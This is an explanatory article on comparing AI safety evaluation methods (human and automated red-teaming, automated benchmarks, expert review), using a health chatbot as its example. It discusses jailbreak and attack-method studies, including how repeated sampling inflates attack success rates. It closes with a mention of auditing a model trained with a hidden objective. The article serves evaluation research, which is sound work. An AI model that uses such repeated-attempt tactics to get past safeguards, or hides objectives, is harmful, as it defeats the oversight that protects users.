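# Fair comparisons between AI safety evaluation methods

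## The three evaluation methods and what it means to compare them

AI safety evaluation aims to find out whether an artificial intelligence system behaves in ways that could harm people. Evaluators rely mainly on three methods. In red-teaming, people ("human red-teaming") or software ("automated red-teaming") try to make the system misbehave. In an automated evaluation, software runs the system on a set of test cases and scores the answers, and no person adapts the cases along the way. In expert review, specialists use their own knowledge to judge the system's outputs, its documents or the records of earlier tests.

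A comparison study compares two or more of these methods and reports which does better, and at what. The target is the AI system that the researchers try the methods on. A finding is a reported failure of the target, and the judge is the person or model that decides whether a finding counts.

The vocabulary used to be less precise than it is in current guidance. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, five at companies and one at the DEF CON hacker conference, and found no agreement on the purpose of red-teaming, who should do it or what it should produce. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, treats automated evaluation, red-team testing and expert assessment as separate activities in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026),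 which covers only automated evaluation.

### One worry, followed through each method

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that answers health questions. Its staff worry that it will give dangerous advice, such as suggesting an antacid and rest to a user who describes crushing chest pain. Real studies show how evaluators would carry out each kind of evaluation.

For human red-teaming, the company recruits clinicians and other testers, who talk to the chatbot as patients or doctors might and ask further questions when an answer looks weak. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise on versions of ChatGPT that are long out of date. Eighty clinicians, students and technical professionals took part. Four versions gave 1,504 responses to their 376 prompts, and 303 of the responses (20.1%)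 were inappropriate. Six medically trained reviewers went over the results. In one exchange, a participant told GPT-3.5 that a pregnant patient's last period was on 1 September, and the model gave a due date of 30 November instead of early June.

The company mostly gets transcripts from this, showing questions and the bad answers they drew. It can also calculate the percentage of answers that were bad, but that figure describes only the questions the testers chose to write, and they were trying to get bad answers. The main cost is people's time, and figures are scarce. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) called the work resource intensive without giving an amount. Feffer and colleagues found that organisations usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they paid experts.

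In automated red-teaming, engineers tell a language model what counts as dangerous advice and have it try to elicit such advice from the chatbot. This attacker model asks a health question, reads the answer and revises the question until the chatbot fails or the attempts run out. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) built a similar system in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. They started with medical exam questions that each tested model had answered correctly, and within five rounds their attackers turned a median of 94% of those answers into wrong ones.

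This method produces a set of failures and an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. The 94% does not measure the share of patients who would get bad advice. Pan and colleagues class several of their alterations as unlikely to occur in a clinic and treat them as tests of how brittle a model's knowledge is. Running the attack on 100 questions cost them about $8 to $12 in fees. A large laboratory can run a much larger search. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) that work across many requests.

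For an automated evaluation, the company would probably use an existing test set. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the obvious candidate. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, describes how HealthBench works. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Physicians then wrote a scoring guide for each conversation, and a model checks each answer against the guide. One subset tests critical behaviours such as sending a user to emergency care, which is what the company is worried about.

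The result is a rate. For example, the chatbot might meet the emergency-care criterion in 93% of the relevant conversations. Most of the work goes into building the test, since 262 physicians worked on HealthBench, while running it again takes little more than computing time. The rate still needs careful interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, warns that error rates on its challenging conversations do not represent average traffic, because OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models handled badly.

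For expert review, the company gives physicians a sample of the chatbot's answers and asks them to judge whether the answers are acceptable, ideally with reasons. Nobody tries to trick the chatbot at this stage. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes a similar process at OpenAI, in which some physicians wrote their own answers to health conversations and a separate panel compared those with the model's answers across 3,500 reviews.

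Expert labour is the expensive part. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to train a safer medical model, had 160 physicians from 14 specialties review tasks over two months. Of these physicians, 47% were in their first or second year of residency, so "expert" covers a wide range of experience. Experts also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion, and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of them, mostly over borderline answers.

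### An example, a rate and a judgement

After using all three methods, the company might have a transcript in which the chatbot missed a heart attack, a score of 93%, and a panel's opinion that the answers are acceptable for adults but too slow to send children to hospital. These results can all be correct because they concern different things: whether a failure can happen, how often it happens on a certain set of cases, and whether a knowledgeable person would tolerate it. Ranking the methods requires choosing a common scale, and there are several options, such as the number of real failures each method finds or the cost of finding one.

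Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a scale that applies to quite different kinds of result. It measures the evidential ceiling, which is the most that a single result could shift someone's belief about a system's safety, given a set amount of testing. Suppose the company asks 1,000 independent questions and sees no dangerous answer. If the chatbot's true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or roughly 1 in 23,000, so the company can more or less rule that rate out. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the company would see no dangerous answer about 99% of the time, so the result tells it almost nothing about whether the danger is there.

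Kaur's results follow the same pattern. Above a certain harm rate, which she shows how to calculate, a clean result on a benchmark (a standard test set) of modest size is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Below that rate, no benchmark of feasible size can provide the evidence of safety she specifies. She checked eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Her argument assumes a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials, and a test set full of near-copies of one question would violate the second assumption. Still, it implies that the better method for evaluating slightly careless advice may not be the better one for evaluating advice that kills one user in a million.

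A red-team exercise that finds no risks is hard to score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the risks may still be high in such cases, particularly where the red team had little access or few resources. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to combine different kinds of evidence in its ARIA programme, which, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, brings expert annotation and feedback from human testers into one tree of scores. That could help with judging a system, but it does not by itself show which source of evidence deserved more trust.

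### Where the methods run into each other

The methods also overlap. HealthBench is an automated evaluation, but physicians wrote its criteria, and some of its conversations came from red-teaming by physicians. Pan and colleagues' attackers are software, but people chose the kinds of alteration they could make. Physicians inspected samples of the altered questions and found 86% to 97% of them valid, depending on the type of alteration. Physicians also checked the automated judges, which agreed with them on 189 of 197 HealthBench items and 186 of 200 privacy items.

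Findings from one method are also reused in others. Pan and colleagues took 131 prompts from the Chang exercise and used them as a fixed test for false medical claims, so questions that clinicians typed by hand became items in an automated evaluation. Laboratories do this routinely. In 2024 Ahmad and colleagues described how OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like those from red-teamers and scored the results with a classifier. OpenAI now also builds fixed sets of adversarial prompts from the output of attacker models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated approaches blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking.

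Comparing the methods can still be useful, but a result showing that automated testing beat human testing is incomplete until the researchers say who picked the goals, wrote the starting questions and checked the findings. Some of these jobs are hard to automate. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported from that year's DEF CON that software did much of the tedious work of prompting but could not determine what counted as a flaw, and that human judges worked through the weekend to assess every submitted report.

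### Random error and bias

If the company runs two methods and one comes out ahead, part of the gap may be random error. This is the part of a result that comes from chance, such as which questions landed in the sample, which of its possible answers the chatbot happened to produce, or how a tired physician read a borderline case. Random error pushes results up about as often as down, so more data reduces it. If a chatbot fails 20% of the time, the failure rate measured with 100 independent questions will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about 0.4. This is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run each test item several times. NIST has worked on statistical models for estimating more precisely how uncertain a benchmark score is.

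Bias is error that is always in the same direction. Collecting more data does not reduce it, and arguably makes matters worse, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number.

The choice of judge can easily bias a comparison. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, scored one model on HealthBench with a different judge from the one OpenAI had used. Its scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published scores on the full test, 11.6 points higher on the hard subset and 6.4 points lower on the consensus subset. At least one of the judges must be inaccurate, and no single correction would bring their scores into line. Yet on cases that physicians had labelled, the new judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. If each arm of a comparison study (a method together with the people, tools and resources the researchers assign to it) had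 its own judge, a difference between the judges could look like a difference between the methods. Collecting ten times as many conversations would make the results more precise but would not remove this bias.

Human judges introduce both kinds of error. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%. A lenient physician distorts a comparison little when judging both arms, but one who judges only one arm biases the comparison in that arm's favour.

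The choice of test items can also bias an evaluation. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful requests from a standard English test set to an open model and got no unsafe responses. Machine translations of the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe responses in 375 attempts. The samples are small and a model labelled the responses, so the exact rates are unreliable, and Gaikwad presents the test only as proof that the gap exists. Running the English list alone, even a thousand times, would not have revealed it. Sometimes the bias comes from a mistake. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the HealthBench scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra nineteen days earlier, because it had misconfigured the test.

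Unintentional rigging is bias that honest researchers build into a comparison study through choices that each look reasonable. Say the company wants to know whether clinicians or attacker software are better at finding dangerous advice. The researchers start from a public list of English questions so that others can repeat the work. They give each method one working day because equal time sounds fair, though the software can make thousands of attempts in a day and a clinician perhaps a few dozen. They count every failed exchange because counting is objective, though the software may report one weakness two hundred times. Together, these choices make the software almost certain to win. Other equally reasonable choices would have made the clinicians win. Researcher allegiance, a prior belief in or stake in one of the methods, can make such choices harder to notice. When the choices settle the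 result before the study begins, they amount to design bias.

### Who acts on the results

Laboratories have the most direct use for comparison studies, because they decide how to divide testing effort. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used fixed test sets, automated attackers that adapt over several turns, and challenging requests drawn from human red-teaming. A laboratory could cut any of these methods if it believed another did the same job more cheaply. Gaikwad reports that several recent studies found that automated attackers find more failures than people do, at lower cost, and that some readers already take this as a sign that human evaluators are becoming dispensable. He thinks the studies show only that software searches a fixed list of harms more efficiently.

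Outside evaluators usually have less money, so buying the wrong method uses up a larger share of their budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, writing for these evaluators, says that what they should prioritise when they cannot afford everything is an open question. It also warns that automating scoring can shift an evaluation towards what a machine can easily score and away from what the evaluator wanted to know.

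Governments both write rules for evaluations and test models themselves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result is sound for the conditions of the test), external validity (it carries over to real use) and reproducibility. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for public comments until the end of March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmarks, one of the three methods. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has since launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, as regulators put more weight on independent testing before release.

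## Choosing the quantity on which methods are compared

An estimand is the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. Two numbers can have different estimands and still look comparable because both are percentages with the same name. Comparing evaluation methods on such numbers is a mistake even if the data were collected correctly.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft explain the idea with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial. Researchers who call the new treatment superior also claim that the difference would hold for future patients, and that three-year survival is a good measure of superiority even though side effects and cost matter too. Nobody would accept a trial that compared two-year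 survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that studies of AI attack methods often make a very similar comparison.

### What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals a method achieves, not the share of its attacks that succeed. A goal is typically one harmful request, and a method may make many attempts at each. The estimand is the probability that the method achieves a goal drawn at random. To define that probability, researchers have to specify a success criterion, a distribution of goals and a set of constraints.

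The success criterion defines which responses count as failures of the target. It represents the verdict of an ideal judge, which the actual judge only approximates. A precise criterion can still be useless, as Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate with the example of defining bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Sensible criteria can also conflict. Most jailbreaking studies treat a refusal as safe, but NIST (2025), in the pilot of its ARIA programme, counted a violation both when an application released prohibited information and when it withheld permitted information. A chatbot that refused every request would be safe by the first criterion but would violate the second whenever a user asked for permitted information.

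The distribution of goals specifies which goals matter and how often each comes up. For the health chatbot, it could be the questions patients ask or the requests of someone trying to obtain a lethal dose, and the same method would have a different success probability on each. If a target fails more often on requests about adult content than on requests about crime, the reason may be that the two sets differ in difficulty. The comparison would make sense if both sets came from real use, because it would then show which harm users meet more often.

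The constraints cover what a method may use, such as the number of conversation turns, access to the target's inner workings, or advance access to the test requests. If designers tune a method on the requests used for scoring, it has an advantage over methods developed without them.

Chouldechova and colleagues state two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the estimands would support the claim the researchers want to make. Measurement validity means that the reported rates measure those estimands.

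A comparison can be invalid even when the estimands match. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attack methods on eight models, using 160 requests that they wrote to violate companies' usage policies. They reported success rates above 0.80 for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. Several requests asked only whether the model could do something, not for it to do so. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety. Judge errors can also distort the rates, particularly if the judge makes more mistakes on one arm's results than on the other's.

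### One response against 392

The best worked example of incoherent estimands comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared a new attack method with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for the other, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues used the description of the experiment to work out how each rate was produced.

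For the established method, Huang and colleagues took a single response to each request and had the judge score it. For their own method, they ran the target in 49 configurations and collected eight responses in each, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the judge scored only that one. So 0.31 estimates how often a single response is a failure, while 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses is a failure.

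Suppose each response to a request has the same chance p of being a failure, independently of the others. The chance that all K responses are safe is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is about 0.98. If one failure among the K responses counts as a success for the attacker, the attacker will almost always succeed on a request that gets a bad answer only one time in a hundred.

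| Chance of failure per response | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The average failure rate for single responses does not contain enough information to calculate the share of requests that produce at least one failure over several responses. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 requests. The first always fails on 20 of them and never on the rest, while the second fails one time in five on every request. With one response per request, both have an expected failure rate of 0.20. With 49 responses per request, the expected share of requests with at least one failure stays at 0.20 for the first chatbot and rises to almost 1.00 for the second.

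Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they reran the experiment with 49 responses per request in every configuration. On the 13B model, the single-response rate stayed near 0.2 in most configurations, while the rate of at least one failure in 49 responses rose in some of them. In those configurations, fewer requests had almost no chance of producing a bad answer. The researchers conclude that the gains came from combining such configurations with many repeated attempts, since the configurations alone did little. The pattern was less clear on the smaller 7B model, where the single-response rate rose more noticeably.

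The new method may still be as good as the established one, or better. The established method produces 500 versions of each attack as it runs, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to take 392 of these and count how often at least one succeeds. Without such a comparison, the gap of 0.58 doesn't show which method is better.

### Asking again as a baseline

Chu and colleagues had also tried their 160 requests once each without any attack method, as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the baseline was 0.31. The attack methods, however, had about 50 attempts per request, so Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each unmodified request 50 times. At least one response counted as a failure for 0.83 of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods had reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

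The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Some of the 0.83 presumably comes from acceptable answers to requests that were never harmful. The target's configuration also mattered, because repeating a request doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer. The model is also several years old, and current models may respond quite differently. Still, the result is a problem for any study that compares a sophisticated method's high rate over many attempts with a baseline's rate from a single attempt.

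The same problem arises when comparing people with software. Suppose human testers make one attempt per goal and succeed 20% of the time. Software succeeds on only 3% of its attempts but makes 50 per goal, so it achieves 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%, of its goals. A study that compared 78% with 20% could conclude that the software is the more skilful attacker, even though each of its attempts is nearly seven times less likely to succeed. The software may still be useful because its attempts are cheap, but that is a claim about cost, so the comparison should include both budgets.

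The right number of attempts to measure depends on the danger. A patient with chest pain will probably ask a chatbot once or twice, so the relevant measure is the failure rate for a single response. Someone determined to extract dangerous instructions can ask hundreds of times, so the relevant measure is close to the chance of at least one failure in several hundred attempts.

It is often hard to tell which quantity a published study reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions were often ambiguous and that the calculation was often missing from the released code. Studies may also use the same label for different quantities. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a rate in which a method may try a different approach for each goal, while Yu and colleagues (2024) use it for the rate of the single approach that does best across all goals. If one approach achieves five of ten goals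 and another achieves the other five, the rate is 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

### Four ways to win

Attack success rates suit red-teaming better than they suit expert review. A study that includes all the evaluation methods could compare them on whether they find at least one failure, how many distinct failures they find, how accurately they estimate the frequency of failures, or how well they predict harm in use.

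An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the health chatbot has 20 distinct flaws, five of which will injure a user within three months of release, and it gives dangerous advice in 0.6% of real conversations. Each arm has a week to test it, and at the end also lists the five flaws it rates as most worrying.

| Arm | Time to first failure | Distinct flaws found (of 20) | Estimated failure rate (truth: 0.6%) | Injurious flaws named (of 5) |
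|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming | 4 minutes | 3 | 30% | 1 |
| Human red-teaming | 2 hours | 11 | 15% | 2 |
| Automated evaluation | 30 minutes | 5 | 0.7% | 2 |
| Expert review | 1 day | 6 | 2% | 4 |

The attacker software gets 900 dangerous answers from 3,000 attempts, but it keeps repeating attacks that work, so the 900 come from only three flaws. The human testers get only 45 dangerous answers from 300 conversations, but they find far more flaws because they move from topic to topic. The automated evaluation asks 5,000 questions sampled from those of earlier users, so its rate of dangerous answers is close to the true rate. The physicians find eight dangerous answers in 400 conversations that they picked from a trial. They have a good idea of which mistakes a patient would act on, so they identify four of the five flaws that later hurt someone.

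Each arm has the best result in one column, and an honest team could publish any of the four as its headline. The columns also differ in what counts as a good result. A higher success rate is better when comparing attack methods, but when estimating how often failures occur, the best figure is the one closest to the true rate, and the software's 30% is the worst in the table. Counting distinct flaws requires a rule for when two transcripts show the same flaw, and if the rule treated small enough differences as separate flaws, the software's 900 transcripts would give it the highest count too.

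The choice of quantity should depend on the decision the study will inform. A company deciding whether a safeguard is unbreakable needs only one failure to show that it isn't. Engineers about to repair the chatbot want to find as many distinct flaws as possible. A regulator setting a tolerable error rate needs an accurate estimate of the actual rate. Most people ultimately care about harm in use, which is the hardest quantity to study because researchers have to record each arm's predictions and then wait to score them against what happens.

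### The same applications tested three ways

NIST's ARIA pilot is close to a real version of the table. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications and that NIST tested applications at three levels. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts, like an automated evaluation, but human annotators labelled the responses. In red-teaming, people tried to break the applications' rules. In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes, such as planning a meal.

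NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Red-teaming indicated the most risk for the travel planner, field testing for the television guide, and model testing for the meal planner. A team that tested only one application might well have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method is most sensitive. NIST cautions against comparing the applications with each other because each had a different task. Comparing the methods is also difficult because nobody knows the true level of risk. A higher score may mean that a method detected more of the actual risk or that it overestimated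 it.

The scores also depend on which ratings and prompts they include. Those for red-teaming and field testing match the average of the annotators' labels and the testers' own ratings, while model testing has only annotators' labels because it had no human testers. For the television guide, the annotators' labels alone would put red-teaming ahead of field testing, by 3.75 to 3.58, but including the users' ratings, at 5.00, reverses the order. The model-testing scores rest on very few prompts, three for television and eight for meals, and one of the eight was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". That is a severe test of a meal planner and may not be a typical request.

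NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* gives each of its three levels of testing a different purpose. Model testing is meant to confirm claimed capabilities, red-teaming to stress the system and induce risks, and field testing to examine good and bad effects under regular use. NIST expects field testing to help show whether interactions have these effects, how often, and for whom, so this level comes closest to predicting harm in use.

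ARIA computes the combined score with a tree of scores, which *Branching Out* (2025) calls a measurement tree. In all three examples, the combined score equals the highest of the three levels. A cautious evaluator might want a rule that takes the highest level. But under such a rule, as with repeated attempts, adding another kind of test can raise the combined score and never lower it.

### A gap on one scale and a tie on another

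The research group Epoch AI has found that model rankings also depend on the chosen quantity when measuring capability rather than safety. On Epoch's benchmark index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch also graded the models on tasks from its own work, using the standards it sets for its employees, and the two tied at an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

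The 65% is a share of the items on a grading rubric. Hong and colleagues explain that work with this score would still be sent back for revision, and that a model may earn its points on the easier items. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in that round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so the results partly reflect which tasks remained.

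Epoch later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index. A pass-or-fail score would therefore not distinguish those two from the other four.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on the test. Both reasons could apply to safety benchmarks. An automated evaluation might then give two chatbots the same score when a panel of physicians would clearly rate one above the other, even if both procedures were carried out correctly.

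### Red-teaming without a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to studies that produce success rates for comparison. Much red-teaming aims instead to provide what they call an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure can happen, or to find a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. A team that wants one convincing transcript of a missed heart attack does not need to sample its goals from a defined distribution or log every failed attempt, so a success rate calculated from its notes would mean very little.

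A study comparing human testers with software can easily be unfair to the humans if they move on once they have demonstrated a flaw, while the software works through a list of goals until its attempts run out. The software's higher success rate then mostly reflects the difference in instructions. The study could instead compare whether each method found a particular flaw, or how many distinct flaws each method found. Showing that a flaw exists still depends on the success criterion, because a transcript is proof only if the response in it really is a failure.

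## Deciding which reported failures are real

To compare evaluation methods, researchers have to decide which findings are real failures of the target. The answer they treat as true is the study's reference standard. Usability researchers had the same problem when comparing ways of finding faults in software interfaces. Hartson, Andre and Williges (2003), in *Criteria For Evaluating Usability Evaluation Methods*, wrote that people could choose from a variety of such methods but had little understanding of what each could do. The measures that usability researchers developed also work for AI safety.

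### Hits, misses and false alarms

Cockton and Woolrych (2002), in *Sale Must End*, compare the problems that a method predicts with the problems that test users actually have. A hit is a finding that turns out to be real, a false alarm is a finding that does not, and a miss is a real problem that the method failed to report. They use three measures, which they took from earlier work by Sears:

- thoroughness = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
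- precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)
- effectiveness = thoroughness × precision

Thoroughness is the share of the target's real failures that a method finds. Precision, which usability researchers call "validity", is the share of its findings that are real. Andre (2000), in *Determining the Effectiveness of the Usability Problem Inspector*, argues that neither is enough alone, because a thorough method may also report many false problems, and a precise one may miss many real problems.

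Suppose researchers plant 20 flaws in a health chatbot and have two methods look for them.

| Method | Findings | Real flaws found | Thoroughness | Precision | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| B | 40 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Method A is more effective by this measure, but a safety team might still prefer B. B found four more flaws than A and raised 21 more false alarms. If a physician needs an hour to dismiss each false alarm, using B takes about 21 more hours of a physician's time, which is worthwhile if one of the four extra flaws could kill somebody. Multiplying thoroughness by precision hides this tradeoff, so readers can't weigh it if a study reports only the product.

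A method can also become more thorough but less precise just by reporting more failures. As Cockton and Woolrych pooled predictions from more analysts, thoroughness levelled off, precision fell, and effectiveness peaked at seven or eight analysts.

### When two findings describe one flaw

Somebody has to merge duplicate findings before the scores above can be calculated. Findings are usually transcripts or written descriptions, and Andre notes that two observers may describe the same problem in very different words. Experts normally decide which descriptions match, and their decisions vary a lot.

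Merging repeated false alarms can change which method wins. Suppose all 24 of B's false alarms come from one misunderstanding, such as treating the chatbot's standard advice to see a doctor as a refusal to help. If the researchers merge them, B has 17 findings, of which 16 are real. Its precision rises to 0.94 and its effectiveness to 0.75, well ahead of A. If they merge duplicate hits but leave the false alarms separate, B stays behind. The merged count shows how many different mistakes B makes, and the unmerged count shows how much work it creates for the people who check its findings. Either count could be reasonable, but the researchers need to choose one before they see the results and use it for both methods.

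One possible rule is to count two findings as the same flaw if one repair would fix both. This rule is harder to apply to a language model than to a web page, because retraining can remove many unrelated failures at once.

### Four reference standards

In the example, the researchers know all the real flaws because they planted them. Suppose they didn't know, and took the 16 real flaws that B found as the full list, as they might if B were the established method. Usability researchers often treat the results of a laboratory test with users as the full list, although Andre points out that such tests also miss problems.

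If A found nine of B's 16 flaws, its thoroughness is now 9/16. The other three real flaws it found count as false alarms, so its precision is 9/15 and its effectiveness is 0.34. B's thoroughness is 1 by definition and its precision is still 0.40, so its effectiveness is 0.40. B now scores higher than A, reversing the earlier order, although neither method's findings have changed.

Another option is to pool everything that any method found. Andre shows that this makes precision useless, because every finding is in the pool, so every method's precision is 1. If the two methods share only those nine findings, the pool has 15 + 40 − 9 = 46 entries, and B scores far better than A because its false alarms now count as discoveries. The pool works better if experts first remove the findings that aren't real. That leaves 19 flaws and gives scores only slightly above the true ones, because the pool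 lacks the one flaw that both methods missed.

| Reference standard | Flaws treated as real | Effectiveness of A | Effectiveness of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted flaws | 20 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Real flaws found by B | 16 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Everything either method reported | 46 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Everything reported, after experts remove false alarms | 19 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The last row assumes that the experts are always right. But an expert consensus favours methods that find familiar, obvious failures, because experts recognise those most easily. Many cases are also unclear, and qualified people often disagree about them, as the physicians did over HealthBench answers. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous and then settled their disagreements. Only 132 ended up clearly safe or clearly harmful. The researchers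 had deliberately included many responses that automated judges disagreed about, so an ordinary sample would probably have a smaller share of unclear cases, but a study still needs a rule for them. If it drops them, a method that mostly draws out half-harmful answers loses most of its findings. If it counts them as failures, that method may score best.

Later incidents are the reference standard closest to what people care about. Andre writes that the number of real problems in a system can only be known after release, with data on every user. But incidents are a biased sample of failures. Some flaws are too rare to cause an incident during the study, and users may not notice or report the harm from others. Repairs cause a worse bias, because if the company fixes a flaw that method A found, the flaw never hurts anyone and A's finding looks like a false alarm. A method whose findings nobody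 acted on would look more accurate. Researchers could avoid this by leaving known flaws in place, but that would be hard to justify for dangerous ones.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests, and weak study designs tend to make the tests look more accurate than they are. One common fault is to check positive results thoroughly and negative results less thoroughly or not at all. Comparisons of AI evaluation methods often have the same fault. Researchers check the failures each method reported and assume that the rest of the target's behaviour was fine, so they never count the failures that the methods missed.

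Yang, Mallett and colleagues (2021) developed *QUADAS-C*, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies that compare diagnostic tests. Its criteria include whether every patient had all the tests or was randomly assigned to one, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the results of the others. By analogy, AI evaluators should run every method on the same targets or assign targets to methods at random. Someone checking one method's finding should also not know whether another method reported it, since that agreement may make the finding look more believable.

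### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Researchers can sometimes use the overlap between the flaws that two methods find to estimate how many flaws both missed. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. An ecologist marks a batch of fish, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

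In the example, A found nine of the 16 flaws that B found, or 56%. If A is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not B found it, then the 12 flaws A found should be about 56% of the total, which makes the total 12 × 16 ÷ 9, or about 21. The true number is 20. In general, if the methods find n₁ and n₂ real flaws, and both find m of them, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

The estimate depends on the two methods being independent, and they rarely are, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a target has 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each method finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 45 flaws, and on average they share 32.5. The formula gives a total of about 62, and the methods have found about 58 between them, so the researchers would think only about five were left, when more than 40 are. This happens even if the teams never communicate.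 Two attacker models trained on similar text would probably find even more of the same flaws, which would make the estimate lower still.

Dependence can also push the estimate up. If human testers mainly use questions about children and software mainly uses questions about drugs, they will share few findings even if there are few flaws. Failing to recognise duplicates has the same effect. If the researchers had recognised only six of the nine shared flaws in the original example, they would have estimated 32 flaws instead of 21. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a target has few flaws left, particularly if the methods search in similar ways.

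### What planted-flaw studies have found

AI researchers plant a flaw in a model by training it to misbehave in a particular way, then ask other people, or software, to find it. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. A result like this measures thoroughness, but it provides little evidence about precision unless the teams also examine models with nothing wrong with them.

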